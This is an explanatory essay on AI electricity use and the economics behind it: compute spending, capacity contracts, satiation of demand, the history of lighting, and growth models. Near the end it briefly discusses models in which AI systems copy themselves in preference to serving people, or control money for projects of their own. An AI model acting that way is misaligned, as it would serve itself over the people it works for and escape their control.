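Only a minority of research compute goes into the models that people end up using. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training runs at about 10 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never release. This spending is part of X in the formula for a company's electricity use, and limiting the size of requests would not reduce it directly.

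Research and requests are hard to separate. When an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to fix a program, the accounts include that request under research. Research also depends on expected requests, because investors pay for it in the hope that the resulting models will attract customers. Research would probably carry on as before if people sent 10 per cent fewer requests next month, but investors might cut research budgets at once if they came to expect 10 per cent fewer requests in 2030.

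Epoch AI estimated in May that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI laboratories at Google and Meta) together used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In September, it put their use at the equivalent of about 6.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, out of perhaps 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips. That is between 38 and 51 per cent, though the estimates for Google and Meta are very uncertain.

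The rest supported other developers' language models, image and video generators, research in biology and robotics, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks. A social network runs its models whenever someone scrolls, so scrolling is also a kind of request, even though the user hasn't asked a question.

These figures allow a rough check on the earlier estimates of electricity use. If the five developers used 38 per cent of AI compute and half of that served requests, their requests took about 19 per cent of all AI compute. The same share of the 175 terawatt-hours that Gartner expects AI servers to use in 2026 would be about 33 terawatt-hours, or about 6 per cent of data-centre electricity. This is within the range of 2 to 46 terawatt-hours estimated from token counts for the whole world.

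### How capacity can create demand

Requests bring in revenue, which pays for more capacity. Anthropic's accounts show this loop beginning to support itself, as the company's revenue for every dollar it spent on compute rose from 40 cents in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. When that figure was below a dollar, revenue did not cover the machines already in use, so investors had to pay for expansion. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.6 billion and its compute bill at $7.33 billion.

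In the third quarter of 2026, revenue fell back to about $1.70 per dollar of compute, largely because of the expensive short-term capacity. That still leaves money for growth, though some of it goes to staff, marketing and partners' fees.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres. About half falls due before December 2030 and the rest by 2045. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that about $70 billion is due within a year, and that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The $895 billion excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed price.

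Many of these contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it does not need it. The September Reuters article *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, based on an earlier version of the filing, reported that about 80 per cent of the commitments either could not be cancelled or were payable regardless of use. If Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum with Google, it must pay the difference.

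Contracts like these change what an extra request costs. Suppose a company must pay $100 million a month for capacity, but its customers use only $70 million of it. The company pays the other $30 million whether or not anyone uses that capacity. It can give free users access to the idle machines at almost no extra cost, and some of those users may later pay. It can also cut prices, or switch on an AI feature for everyone who already uses one of its products. In each case, committing to capacity for expected requests helps to create those requests.

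There is little evidence yet that Anthropic offers free access in order to use idle machines. The cost of serving its free users rose from at most $119 million in the first half of 2025 to at most $640 million a year later, but Anthropic was short of capacity during that time and presumably wanted to win future customers. Google's search summaries, which create AI requests by default, are a better example, though Google may have cared more about protecting its search business than about using its chips.

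The owner of spare computing capacity can rent it to a competitor or use it for research, so spare capacity does not have to create new demand. xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre for its own models, then agreed to rent all of it, and part of a second site, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic shares its computing capacity across all its work, so chips that customers don't need can run experiments.

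### The case that companies are building too much

If capacity is growing because companies expect demand, a change in expectations could stop that growth. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that many large businesses still use AI in basic ways, with a handful of agents and little of the infrastructure they would need for more important work. If the new machines arrive before demand from these businesses does, Anthropic will have to pay for idle computers. It could also lose customers to cheaper models.

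Anthropic needs to grow a great deal to avoid this. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives. Its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue kept growing at its latest rate of 47 per cent a quarter, it would pass $103 billion a year within about four months. But growth had slowed from 144 per cent the quarter before, and revenue also has to cover Anthropic's other costs.

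Data centre construction could end because lenders pull back, even while customers still want more capacity. Shetti and Basil's Reuters report, *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* (in French translation), describes growing worry on Wall Street about data centres paid for with debt. Anthropic warns in its filing that some suppliers depend on outside finance, and that if they lose it, the promised capacity could arrive late, shrink or never come. Guarantees such as Broadcom's make each loan safer, but the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, quoted by UA.News, noted that they can concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

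Even without a crisis, the present pace would be hard to sustain. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to take a growing share of the world's chips for a few years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total production. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, which Epoch thinks would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

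High prices and long queues are some evidence against overbuilding, but they may also arise because companies that fear a shortage book more than they need. Suppliers can't easily tell these extra bookings from real use. In China, senior officials have warned against overinvestment, and developers have already cancelled many data-centre projects.

A fall in expected demand would affect some parts of the supply chain sooner than others. Developers could drop plans that exist only as applications to a grid operator. Anthropic could end most of its deal with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, but it would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments. Nearly complete chip factories and power plants would probably open anyway.

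The chips already installed would also keep working. Their owners would compete for fewer customers, so the price of computing would fall, perhaps far enough to attract uses that nobody would pay for in 2026. Electricity use might therefore fall much less than investment. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and in a long slump companies would replace fewer of them, while the grid connections and power plants would remain for whoever needed them next.

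## Whether human wants and budgets run out

However cheap computing becomes, somebody has to want what it produces and be able to pay for it. Economists call the point at which people want no more of something, even if it is free, satiation. If people can reach that point with AI, cheaper tokens will eventually add little use, and better chips will start to save electricity.

### Keynes's forecast and the hours in a day

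In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because meeting those needs lifts them above other people. He thought relative needs might have no limit, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected people in the richer countries to satisfy their absolute needs within a hundred years, if they avoided major wars and large population increases. They would then prefer to spend their energy on other things, and a fifteen-hour working week would be enough for most of them.

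Keynes forecast that living standards would rise between fourfold and eightfold in a century, and British income per person did rise more than fivefold between 1900 and 2000. But the fifteen-hour week he also forecast never came. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. The failed forecast of shorter hours is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that human wants run out. Some people kept working because they wanted more, but others may never have received enough income to work less.

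The time people have to read limits their use of AI text more firmly than their needs do. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens in an hour. If everyone in the world read AI text for an hour a day, they would read about 60 quadrillion tokens a year. All providers together generate perhaps 18 quadrillion a year, if a ninth of the 160 quadrillion tokens they process is output. At the tenfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated, output would exceed what everyone could read in that daily hour in little more than six months.

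Text for people to read therefore can't support growth at that pace for long. But nobody reads most of what a coding agent writes, and the fixed length of a day doesn't limit how much electricity is used each hour. Bahi's figure for a short video clip is 124 watt-hours. If a clip lasts ten seconds, an hour of video made for a single viewer takes about 45 kilowatt-hours. If a billion people each watched an hour a day, they would use about 16,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than 30 times as much as all data centres used in 2025. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost each viewer about $4.50 an hour, so for most of them money would limit viewing before time did.

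### The record of artificial light

Few services have fallen in price as much as artificial light, and economists can trace its price and use over three centuries. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) estimated how strongly British use responded to price and income. They measured light in lumen-hours. In 1800, the average person used as much light each day as a wax candle (about 13 lumens) gives in a quarter of an hour. By 2000, the average person used as much as a 100-watt filament bulb gives when left on day and night.

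In the table below, income elasticity is the percentage rise in use for each one per cent rise in income. Both elasticities are averages for the decade starting in the year shown. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures for price, use and income.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (in 2000 pounds) | Lumen-hours per person | Price elasticity | Income elasticity | Share of income spent on light |
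|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2% |

Price elasticity peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, and income elasticity peaked at 3.3 in the 1880s and 1890s. Price elasticity was high enough for backfire only until about 1900.

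Fouquet and Pearson think demand became so responsive because gas and then kerosene brought good light to people who had never had it. A little light only helps with chores after dark, and people wanted more so they could also work, study and go out in the evening. Once such evenings were ordinary, higher incomes or lower prices raised demand less.

The elasticities are uncertain. Fouquet and Pearson estimated them over overlapping 50-year periods, left out some mid-nineteenth-century results that made no sense, and accept that the pattern could be an artefact of their method. But the raw totals fit the same pattern. Use per person grew more than 200-fold in the nineteenth century, when it would have grown less than 60-fold if both elasticities had always been 1. In the twentieth century it grew about 50-fold, compared with about 500-fold under the same assumption.

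Where satiation came, it was slow and incomplete. Use per person still quadrupled between 1950 and 2000, and a price elasticity of 0.6 still implies rebound of more than 50 per cent. In *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, Fouquet (2015) found similar patterns for heating and transport. Income elasticities peaked at about 2.3 for heating and 3.0 for transport in the nineteenth century, and took almost a hundred years to fall to 1.

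It is hard to say where AI stands on this curve. People may respond less to prices once they are rich, in which case demand for AI in rich countries may already be fairly unresponsive. Or they may respond less once they have had plenty of a particular service, in which case AI in 2026 may resemble light in 1850, with the strongest response still ahead. In Britain, incomes and the use of light rose together, so it is hard to separate the two explanations. *Long Run Demand for Energy Services*, a working paper by Fouquet, gives some support to the second. New energy technologies interrupted the decline in elasticities, either by bringing in poorer customers or by offering richer ones something new. The move from chatbots to agents looks like a similar interruption.

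### New wants and rivals

People may keep spending even after they have enough of each particular thing. *Secular satiation* (Saint-Paul, 2021) models economic growth when people can have enough of any one good but companies can invent new ones. In the model, a planner who cared about people's welfare would always introduce enough new goods to prevent satiation, but a market might not. Depending on what everyone expects, the economy can settle into a "leisure society", where people have enough and work less and less, or a "consumption society", where new goods keep them working and buying. Both outcomes are consistent with the model's assumptions, but the model doesn't show which is more likely.

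The history of materials looks more like the consumption society. Oman and colleagues attribute part of the long rise in the world's consumption of energy and materials to a continuous supply of new uses. They also caution that the twentieth century's growth in population and incomes may not return.

Keynes's relative needs are another reason to doubt that wants run out. If a family wants a better AI tutor than the neighbours have, no tutor will satisfy it for long, because the neighbours can upgrade too. Organisations face the same problem when they compete for something that only one side can win. A law firm whose opponent uses agents to search every document in a case has to search as thoroughly. A bank has to look for weaknesses in its own software at least as hard as criminals do, and advertisers have to outbid and outwrite one another for the same customers.

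In a standard economic model of contests, two companies are fighting a lawsuit over $1 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the tokens the two sides use. Each company does best by spending a quarter of the prize, or $250,000, on tokens. If token prices halve, each still spends $250,000, buys twice as many tokens and has the same even chance of winning. The elasticity of demand is exactly 1, however many tokens the companies already use. If the price fell because chips became more efficient, the improvement saves no electricity.

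Rivalry can therefore remove satiation, but spending still has a limit. In this model, as the number of rivals grows beyond two, their total spending rises towards the value of the prize but never passes it. People probably spend less in real contests, because the facts of a case or the quality of a product also affect who wins.

### How far a budget can stretch

A household, a company or the whole world can use only the resources that somebody pays for. Resource use is

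R = Y × b × q,

where Y is income, b is the share of income spent on AI, and q is the amount of the resource that each dollar of that spending buys. If income and the price elasticity ε stay constant, b varies with price as p^(1 − ε). So when ε is above 1 and prices fall, the share keeps rising, and it can't pass 100 per cent.

How soon this matters depends on how far ε is above 1. The world already invests almost 1 per cent of its output in AI chips and data centres each year, so 1 per cent is a reasonable starting share. In the last column below, prices are assumed to halve every 1.57 years, which is how often computing's energy efficiency has historically doubled.

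| ε | Fall in price that takes the share from 1% to 100% | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100-fold | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 10,000-fold | 21 years |
| 1.2 | 10 billion-fold | 52 years |
| 1.1 | 100 billion billion-fold | 104 years |

People also have to eat and pay rent, so the share must stop rising well before 100 per cent. If it stopped at 10 per cent, the times in the table would halve. At constant income, spending can't keep growing as the share approaches its ceiling, so the elasticity ε must eventually fall to 1 or below, whatever people want.

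Spending on light never came close to the limit of people's budgets. By Fouquet and Pearson's figures, its share of income was only about 2 per cent in the second half of the nineteenth century and then fell by nine-tenths. People had enough light when they could still have afforded much more. AI could take a much larger share, since companies can pay for it with money they used to spend on wages.

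Once b stops rising, R can keep growing only if Y or q grows. q rises only if electricity or equipment gets cheaper, or if AI companies spend more of each dollar on resources and keep less for salaries and profit. Better chips do not by themselves raise q, because they produce more tokens per kilowatt-hour but do not let a dollar buy more kilowatt-hours. If q does not rise, resource use can grow no faster than income.

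The limit could still be very high. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. If a tenth of that were spent on AI, and a tenth of the AI spending bought electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, AI would use about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 20 times as much as all data centres used in 2025. The assumption of constant income may also be wrong, because AI that does paid work could raise income.

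### Songs without listeners, code without users

Satiation limits production only if producers stop when people have had enough. Some AI output already seems to have hardly any audience. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days these make up more than half of new uploads, but they draw only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, usually meaning that a program played the track to collect royalties. At that rate, genuine plays of AI tracks could be less than half a per cent of all streams.

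Some of the gap exists because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. People do listen to AI music elsewhere, often without knowing it. The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter* reports that Deezer examined the libraries of more than 53,000 subscribers who had arrived from other services in October 2026. Of these, 57 per cent had at least one fully AI-generated track. In a separate survey, 74 per cent of streaming users believed they had none in their playlists.

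Uploading songs can make financial sense even when nobody hears most of them. Engadget's *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music* (2026) calls it a numbers game, in which people upload hundreds of tracks a day and hope that one catches on. If a track costs one cent to make and one in 10,000 earns $200, the average track earns two cents, so the uploader doubles the money even though the other 9,999 earn nothing. These uploaders respond to the payment they expect, so the number of listeners matters to them only if it changes that payment.

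The electricity involved is small so far. Even if each track used as much as a video clip, which Bahi puts at 124 watt-hours, 90,000 tracks a day would use about 11 megawatt-hours, compared with 300 megawatt-hours for a billion chat prompts.

Software is a larger and more ambiguous case. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180 per cent more changes to code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, which are finished versions for people to use.

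The gap between 180 and 30 per cent is somewhat too wide, because the first figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that these agents can't publish releases, so the researchers estimated no effect on releases for them. Without those agents, recorded changes rose by 140 per cent, still far more than the 30 per cent rise in releases.

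Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simple version of their model that gives code and review equal weight, tripling the code without increasing review raises finished output by 24 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

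Finished apps then need users. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of the new apps never reached even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people need time to find them.

These results could mean that much of the extra production is waste and that budgets will limit it. Deezer has begun to delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody has streamed for six months, which makes mass uploading less profitable. Companies such as Uber have capped what their staff can spend on coding tools. If firms find that three times as much code brings few extra products, they should eventually pay for less of it.

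The other reading is that human attention is ceasing to limit production. A script that an agent writes, runs once and deletes may be useful even though nobody publishes it. Demirer and colleagues' data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, so the missing output might be in that software. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume by 30%, but not software releases* describes a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton that makes this less likely. They examined records from more than 700 software companies. After agents arrived, companies produced 30 per cent more lines of code but completed tasks and major features at about the same rate as before. Code took 49 per cent longer to pass review, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often.

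People were therefore still the bottleneck in early 2026, and waste explains more of the evidence. Agents could remove that bottleneck by taking over the checking. In March 2026 four-fifths of the companies in the Harvard study used AI for some code review, but agents wrote only 23 per cent of the review comments. If agents wrote nearly all the comments, every extra change could trigger more review requests without waiting for a person. The company would still pay for those requests, so its budget would limit them.

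### If AI did exactly what people wanted

Some writers on alignment think that people with fully obedient AI would use it mainly to raise their own consumption. They expect the AI to make its owners much richer, and the owners to spend the extra wealth much as they spend their income now. In US spending data for 2019, gifts and charity made up about 3 per cent of a typical household's budget. People would also have little reason to buy an AI that worked for humanity as a whole when they could have one that worked for them.

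Critics reply that selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy once everyone is very rich. Moral aims, such as creating as many happy lives as possible, have no such limit, so they might take most of the resources in the long run. Defenders of the original view answer that people are already far richer than their ancestors and don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. This disagreement matters less for total resource use than it seems to, because satisfying selfish wants would not stop growth if people then put their wealth into aims that always need more.

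Others doubt that consumers will decide the matter. Companies and governments that seek power may have more influence than households, and could spend vast resources on military competition or races for status. People might also choose restraint. Someone who already pays for a gym might buy an AI that pushes them to exercise as planned, and a group might build one that limits its members' spending for their grandchildren's sake. An obedient AI would carry out these requests as readily as a request for a bigger house.

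## Growth when AI labour helps to build more AI

AI that does paid work could raise people's incomes year after year, giving them more to spend on AI requests. Growth theory, the part of economics that explains why output rises over decades, describes when this can continue.

### An economy that can build its own workers

Economists usually model output as something capital and labour produce together. Capital means machines, buildings and other things people have made and can make more of. But companies can't manufacture workers, and each machine added to a fixed workforce raises output by less than the one before.

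Suppose an economy has $100 trillion of capital and produces $30 trillion a year. People save a quarter of that, $7.5 trillion, and invest it in new capital, while $5 trillion of old capital wears out. Capital grows by 2.5 per cent in the first year. But in a common version of the model, doubling the capital raises output by only 26 per cent. Growth stops when capital reaches about $184 trillion and output about $37 trillion, because wear then equals investment.

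Now suppose that compute can do everything workers do. Companies can build both inputs, so doubling the machines doubles the output:

Y = A × K,

where Y is output, K is capital and A is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. If people save a share s of output and capital loses a share δ of its value each year, the economy grows at the rate

s × A − δ.

In the example, growth is 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.05, or 2.5 per cent a year, and stays at that rate. If better AI doubled A, growth would rise to 10 per cent. But AI chips wear out or become outdated much faster than buildings. If capital lost 20 per cent of its value a year and people still saved a quarter of output, each dollar of capital would have to produce more than 80 cents a year for the economy to grow.

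In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones add technical progress at a steady rate g, so output grows at a rate of g + sA − δ. If A in the example rose by 2 per cent a year, output would grow by 4.5 per cent in the first year, 12 per cent after 35 years and 27 per cent after 70.

Growth can be faster still if AI also does all the research. More output pays for more machines, the machines find more ideas, and the ideas raise output. If past ideas make new ones easier to find, output in this model becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equations must leave out something that would eventually limit growth.

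AI research might speed itself up even without more chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, so a discovery that halves the compute an AI researcher needs doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. Progress accelerates if the extra researchers speed it up more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. But AI researchers also need chips for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI can replace human researchers, explicitly leaves this need out. The need could seriously constrain progress, since AI companies already use far more research compute for experiments and other development than for final training runs.

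### Tasks that hold back the rest

The formula for endless growth assumes that machines can do every task. Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy where some tasks still need people and doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is below 1 when inputs are hard to swap.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI provides an unlimited amount of some tasks while the rest stay as they are. If the unlimited tasks made up 2 per cent of the economy, total output would rise by about 2 per cent. If they made up half, output would double, and at 90 per cent it would rise tenfold. Each is a one-time rise, after which the remaining tasks limit output.

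In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Nearly all tasks end up automated, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. Automated goods become so cheap that they make up little of people's spending, while the few tasks left to people become expensive. Similarly, economic growth did not accelerate between the Second World War and 2016, even though computers became about 100 billion times faster. Power stations, which computers depend on, improved only modestly over that period.

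The outcome is very sensitive to the elasticity. If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth can explode with only half of all production and research tasks automated. Jones notes on a corrected copy of the chapter that one step in the original proof was wrong, but the economist Philip Trammell has supplied a correct proof.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity below 1 and fitted a model to US history. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines and workers kept improving, private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. They asked ChatGPT when firms had automated each task, a step they call "heroic". In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if the whole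 economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the faster scenario is too slow. Growth in that scenario reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, but the blogger expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30 per cent. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that large gains will come only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. The two therefore disagree mainly about when that will happen. Historical data can't settle the question because they describe machines that could do much less than AI can in 2026.

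Checking AI's work may be one of the last weak links. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification will limit growth more than the cost of automation will. Firms that add agents without adding people to check their work would produce "counterfeit utility", which looks valuable but wastes capital. The software companies whose agents wrote 30 per cent more code without finishing more features seem to be examples of this.

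### Looking for signs of acceleration

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests for whether an economy is approaching runaway growth. The crucial condition is again whether computing can easily replace other inputs. If it can, its share of production rises and growth speeds up. If it can't, even very rapid progress in computing eventually makes little difference to total production.

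Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10 per cent a year. Growth went "off the charts", but only after about 70 years. An economy on such a path could therefore grow at normal rates for decades, so the tests also include earlier signs, such as a rising share of income going to capital. In US data up to about 2014, five of the seven tests were negative. The two positive tests were capital's rising share of income and the rising share of computers, software and other information capital in total capital. By extending those trends, Nordhaus estimated that growth of 20 per cent a year was about a century away or more.

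The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* applies a revised set of 12 indicators to recent US data. In July 2026 it rated two of them as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
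| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; two measures of productivity; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; total energy use |

The two strong ratings are limited evidence of an effect from AI, because both series were already rising before modern AI and the lab compares recent values with their 2010 level. By this method, the lab will eventually give any steadily rising series a strong rating, even if AI has had no effect on it.

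Economists and analysts also disagree about whether AI is raising productivity. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He sees this as the start of a "harvest phase" for AI. The think tank CSIS disagrees in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, noting that the productivity boom of the 1990s came mainly from faster output growth, whereas this one comes mainly from falling working hours. In July, Brynjolfsson's own Stanford lab found no break in productivity growth. So far the data are consistent with a modest effect from AI, or with none.

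### When compute does the essential work

In contrast to the weak-link models, *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if, without more of it, output can't keep growing unless the price of that work rises without limit. Producing energy and advancing science are possible examples. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is supplementary, because the economy can grow while the amount of it stays fixed.

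AI eventually does all the bottleneck work in this model, although people may keep some of the supplementary work. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and A is now the output from each unit of compute. As Q grows, H matters less and less. Output grows as fast as compute, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Their total wages still don't fall below the level before AI, provided that compute and labour are the only scarce inputs, because workers could always produce among themselves as they did before.

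If compute is also used for scientific research, output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With compute growing by 10 per cent a year and β equal to 2, output would grow by 15 per cent a year, which is fast but not a singularity.

Restrepo avoids a singularity by assuming that compute grows at a fixed rate and that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling. In the research model of Aghion and colleagues, higher output pays for more machines, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows efficiency to keep improving. Because Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing, the paper shows what would follow from that growth but does not show that the world can supply it.

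Rough arithmetic suggests that economy is far away. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15, and the world has the equivalent of 12 to 16 million of them. Together they match between 12,000 and 1.6 million brains, a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. The comparison may understate what AI can do, since a good program can need far fewer calculations than a brain.

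*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) allows for a permanent ceiling on automation, because some tasks need physical handling, social judgement or a person to meet a legal requirement. If any of those tasks are bottlenecks, weak links again limit the economy's growth.

### Hammond's case against explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against growth of 30 per cent a year, which would double the world economy in less than three years. In his reply, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine a sustained 30 per cent a year.

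The formula Y = A × K works only if a 1 per cent rise in capital, including AI workers, raises output by exactly 1 per cent. With anything less, diminishing returns eventually end the growth, though this can take a long time. In the example of the $100 trillion economy, if output rises by 0.95 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in capital, growth would stop only after capital had increased more than 3,000-fold.

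New ideas can also make up for diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth can explode even if a 1 per cent rise in capital raises output by only 0.68 per cent, as long as research keeps paying off at the rate estimated from past US data. Hammond doubts that it would. In the same data, the progress from each unit of research effort halves every 13 years, and Hammond expects the return on research to fall towards zero if AI researchers become extremely plentiful. Both positions extrapolate far beyond the historical data, since nobody has observed an economy with billions of AI researchers.

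Hammond also warns against treating the economy as one big firm. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but people get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with hamburgers. The example is less convincing for AI, since the same chips and models can move from one product to another within minutes.

### Whether growth needs human customers

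Hammond's remaining objection is that people are the final consumers. If the owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the world would fill up with unused capital, like China's empty cities.

Standard growth models rule this out by assumption. They divide output between consumption and investment, and whatever people save becomes useful investment. National accounts count new machines as final purchases, like meals, although they treat the electricity a factory buys as an intermediate cost. So the models don't require people to consume much. If people in the $100 trillion economy saved 90 per cent of their income instead of 25, output would grow by 22 per cent a year. They would consume $3 trillion in the first year instead of $22.5 trillion, but after about 12 years they would be consuming more than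 if they had saved 25 per cent. If they saved everything, the economy would grow by 25 per cent a year with no human consumption.

In an online debate about this question, one participant argued that AI systems could create the demand themselves. A growing human population buys more as well as producing more, and a growing population of AI systems could do the same. They would not need to buy consumer goods such as films or cars. Jeff Bezos, for example, spends about $2 billion a year on the rocket company Blue Origin, and an economy would not collapse if everyone spent their spare money on such projects.

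A critic answered that final consumption depends on the buyer's intention. People can spend their own money on rockets without expecting any of it back. But if every large listed company did so, banks and bondholders would lose confidence in being repaid, and the economy would collapse. AI systems would count as final consumers only if they made spending decisions independently of their owners.

The first participant replied that this was only accounting. On a slave plantation, the workers' food is a business cost, like fuel for a tractor. If the workers were freed but ate the same food and harvested the same wheat, their food would count as consumption and measured output would jump, although nothing physical had changed.

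The reply is correct about resource use, because a chip needs the same electricity whether accountants call its output intermediate or final. But the critic has a point about how growth starts, since AI companies in 2026 depend on lenders and shareholders who expect paying customers. Growth without human buyers would require either owners who want ever more capital or AI systems that control money and have projects of their own.

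Even then, growth might not benefit anyone. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from good ones. In every stable outcome, AI makes only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes judging a fully automated economy only by what people buy. Goods that machines make for one another would be priced at zero, so an economy that only built more machines would count as producing nothing.

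Physical growth can also outpace measured output. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people may always want some services from other people, which would limit the measured value of world output while humans remain the final consumers. AI could still transform the physical world at explosive speed.

### Energy and heat

The table shows what would happen if data centres' electricity use reached the projected 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 and then kept growing by 16 per cent a year.

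| Limit | Terawatt-hours a year (approx.) | Years after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All the electricity the world generates today | 31,000 | 24 |
| All the energy people use today | 175,000 | 35 |
| 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 11 million | 63 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.1 billion | 94 |

This is not a forecast. It shows why growth at this rate has to slow within a few decades, whatever happens to demand.

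Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. If data centres used power equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, they would release about 2.4 watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface, not far below the present warming effect of all human emissions. Nuclear and fossil power would add all of this heat, but solar farms would add less, because the ground would have turned much of the same sunlight into heat anyway.

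Nordhaus thought that efficiency could in theory overcome such limits. ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, drew about 150 kilowatts, and the energy needed for each calculation has since fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion. But people used the savings to calculate far more, and data centres now draw about 55 gigawatts on average, roughly 370,000 times as much as ENIAC.

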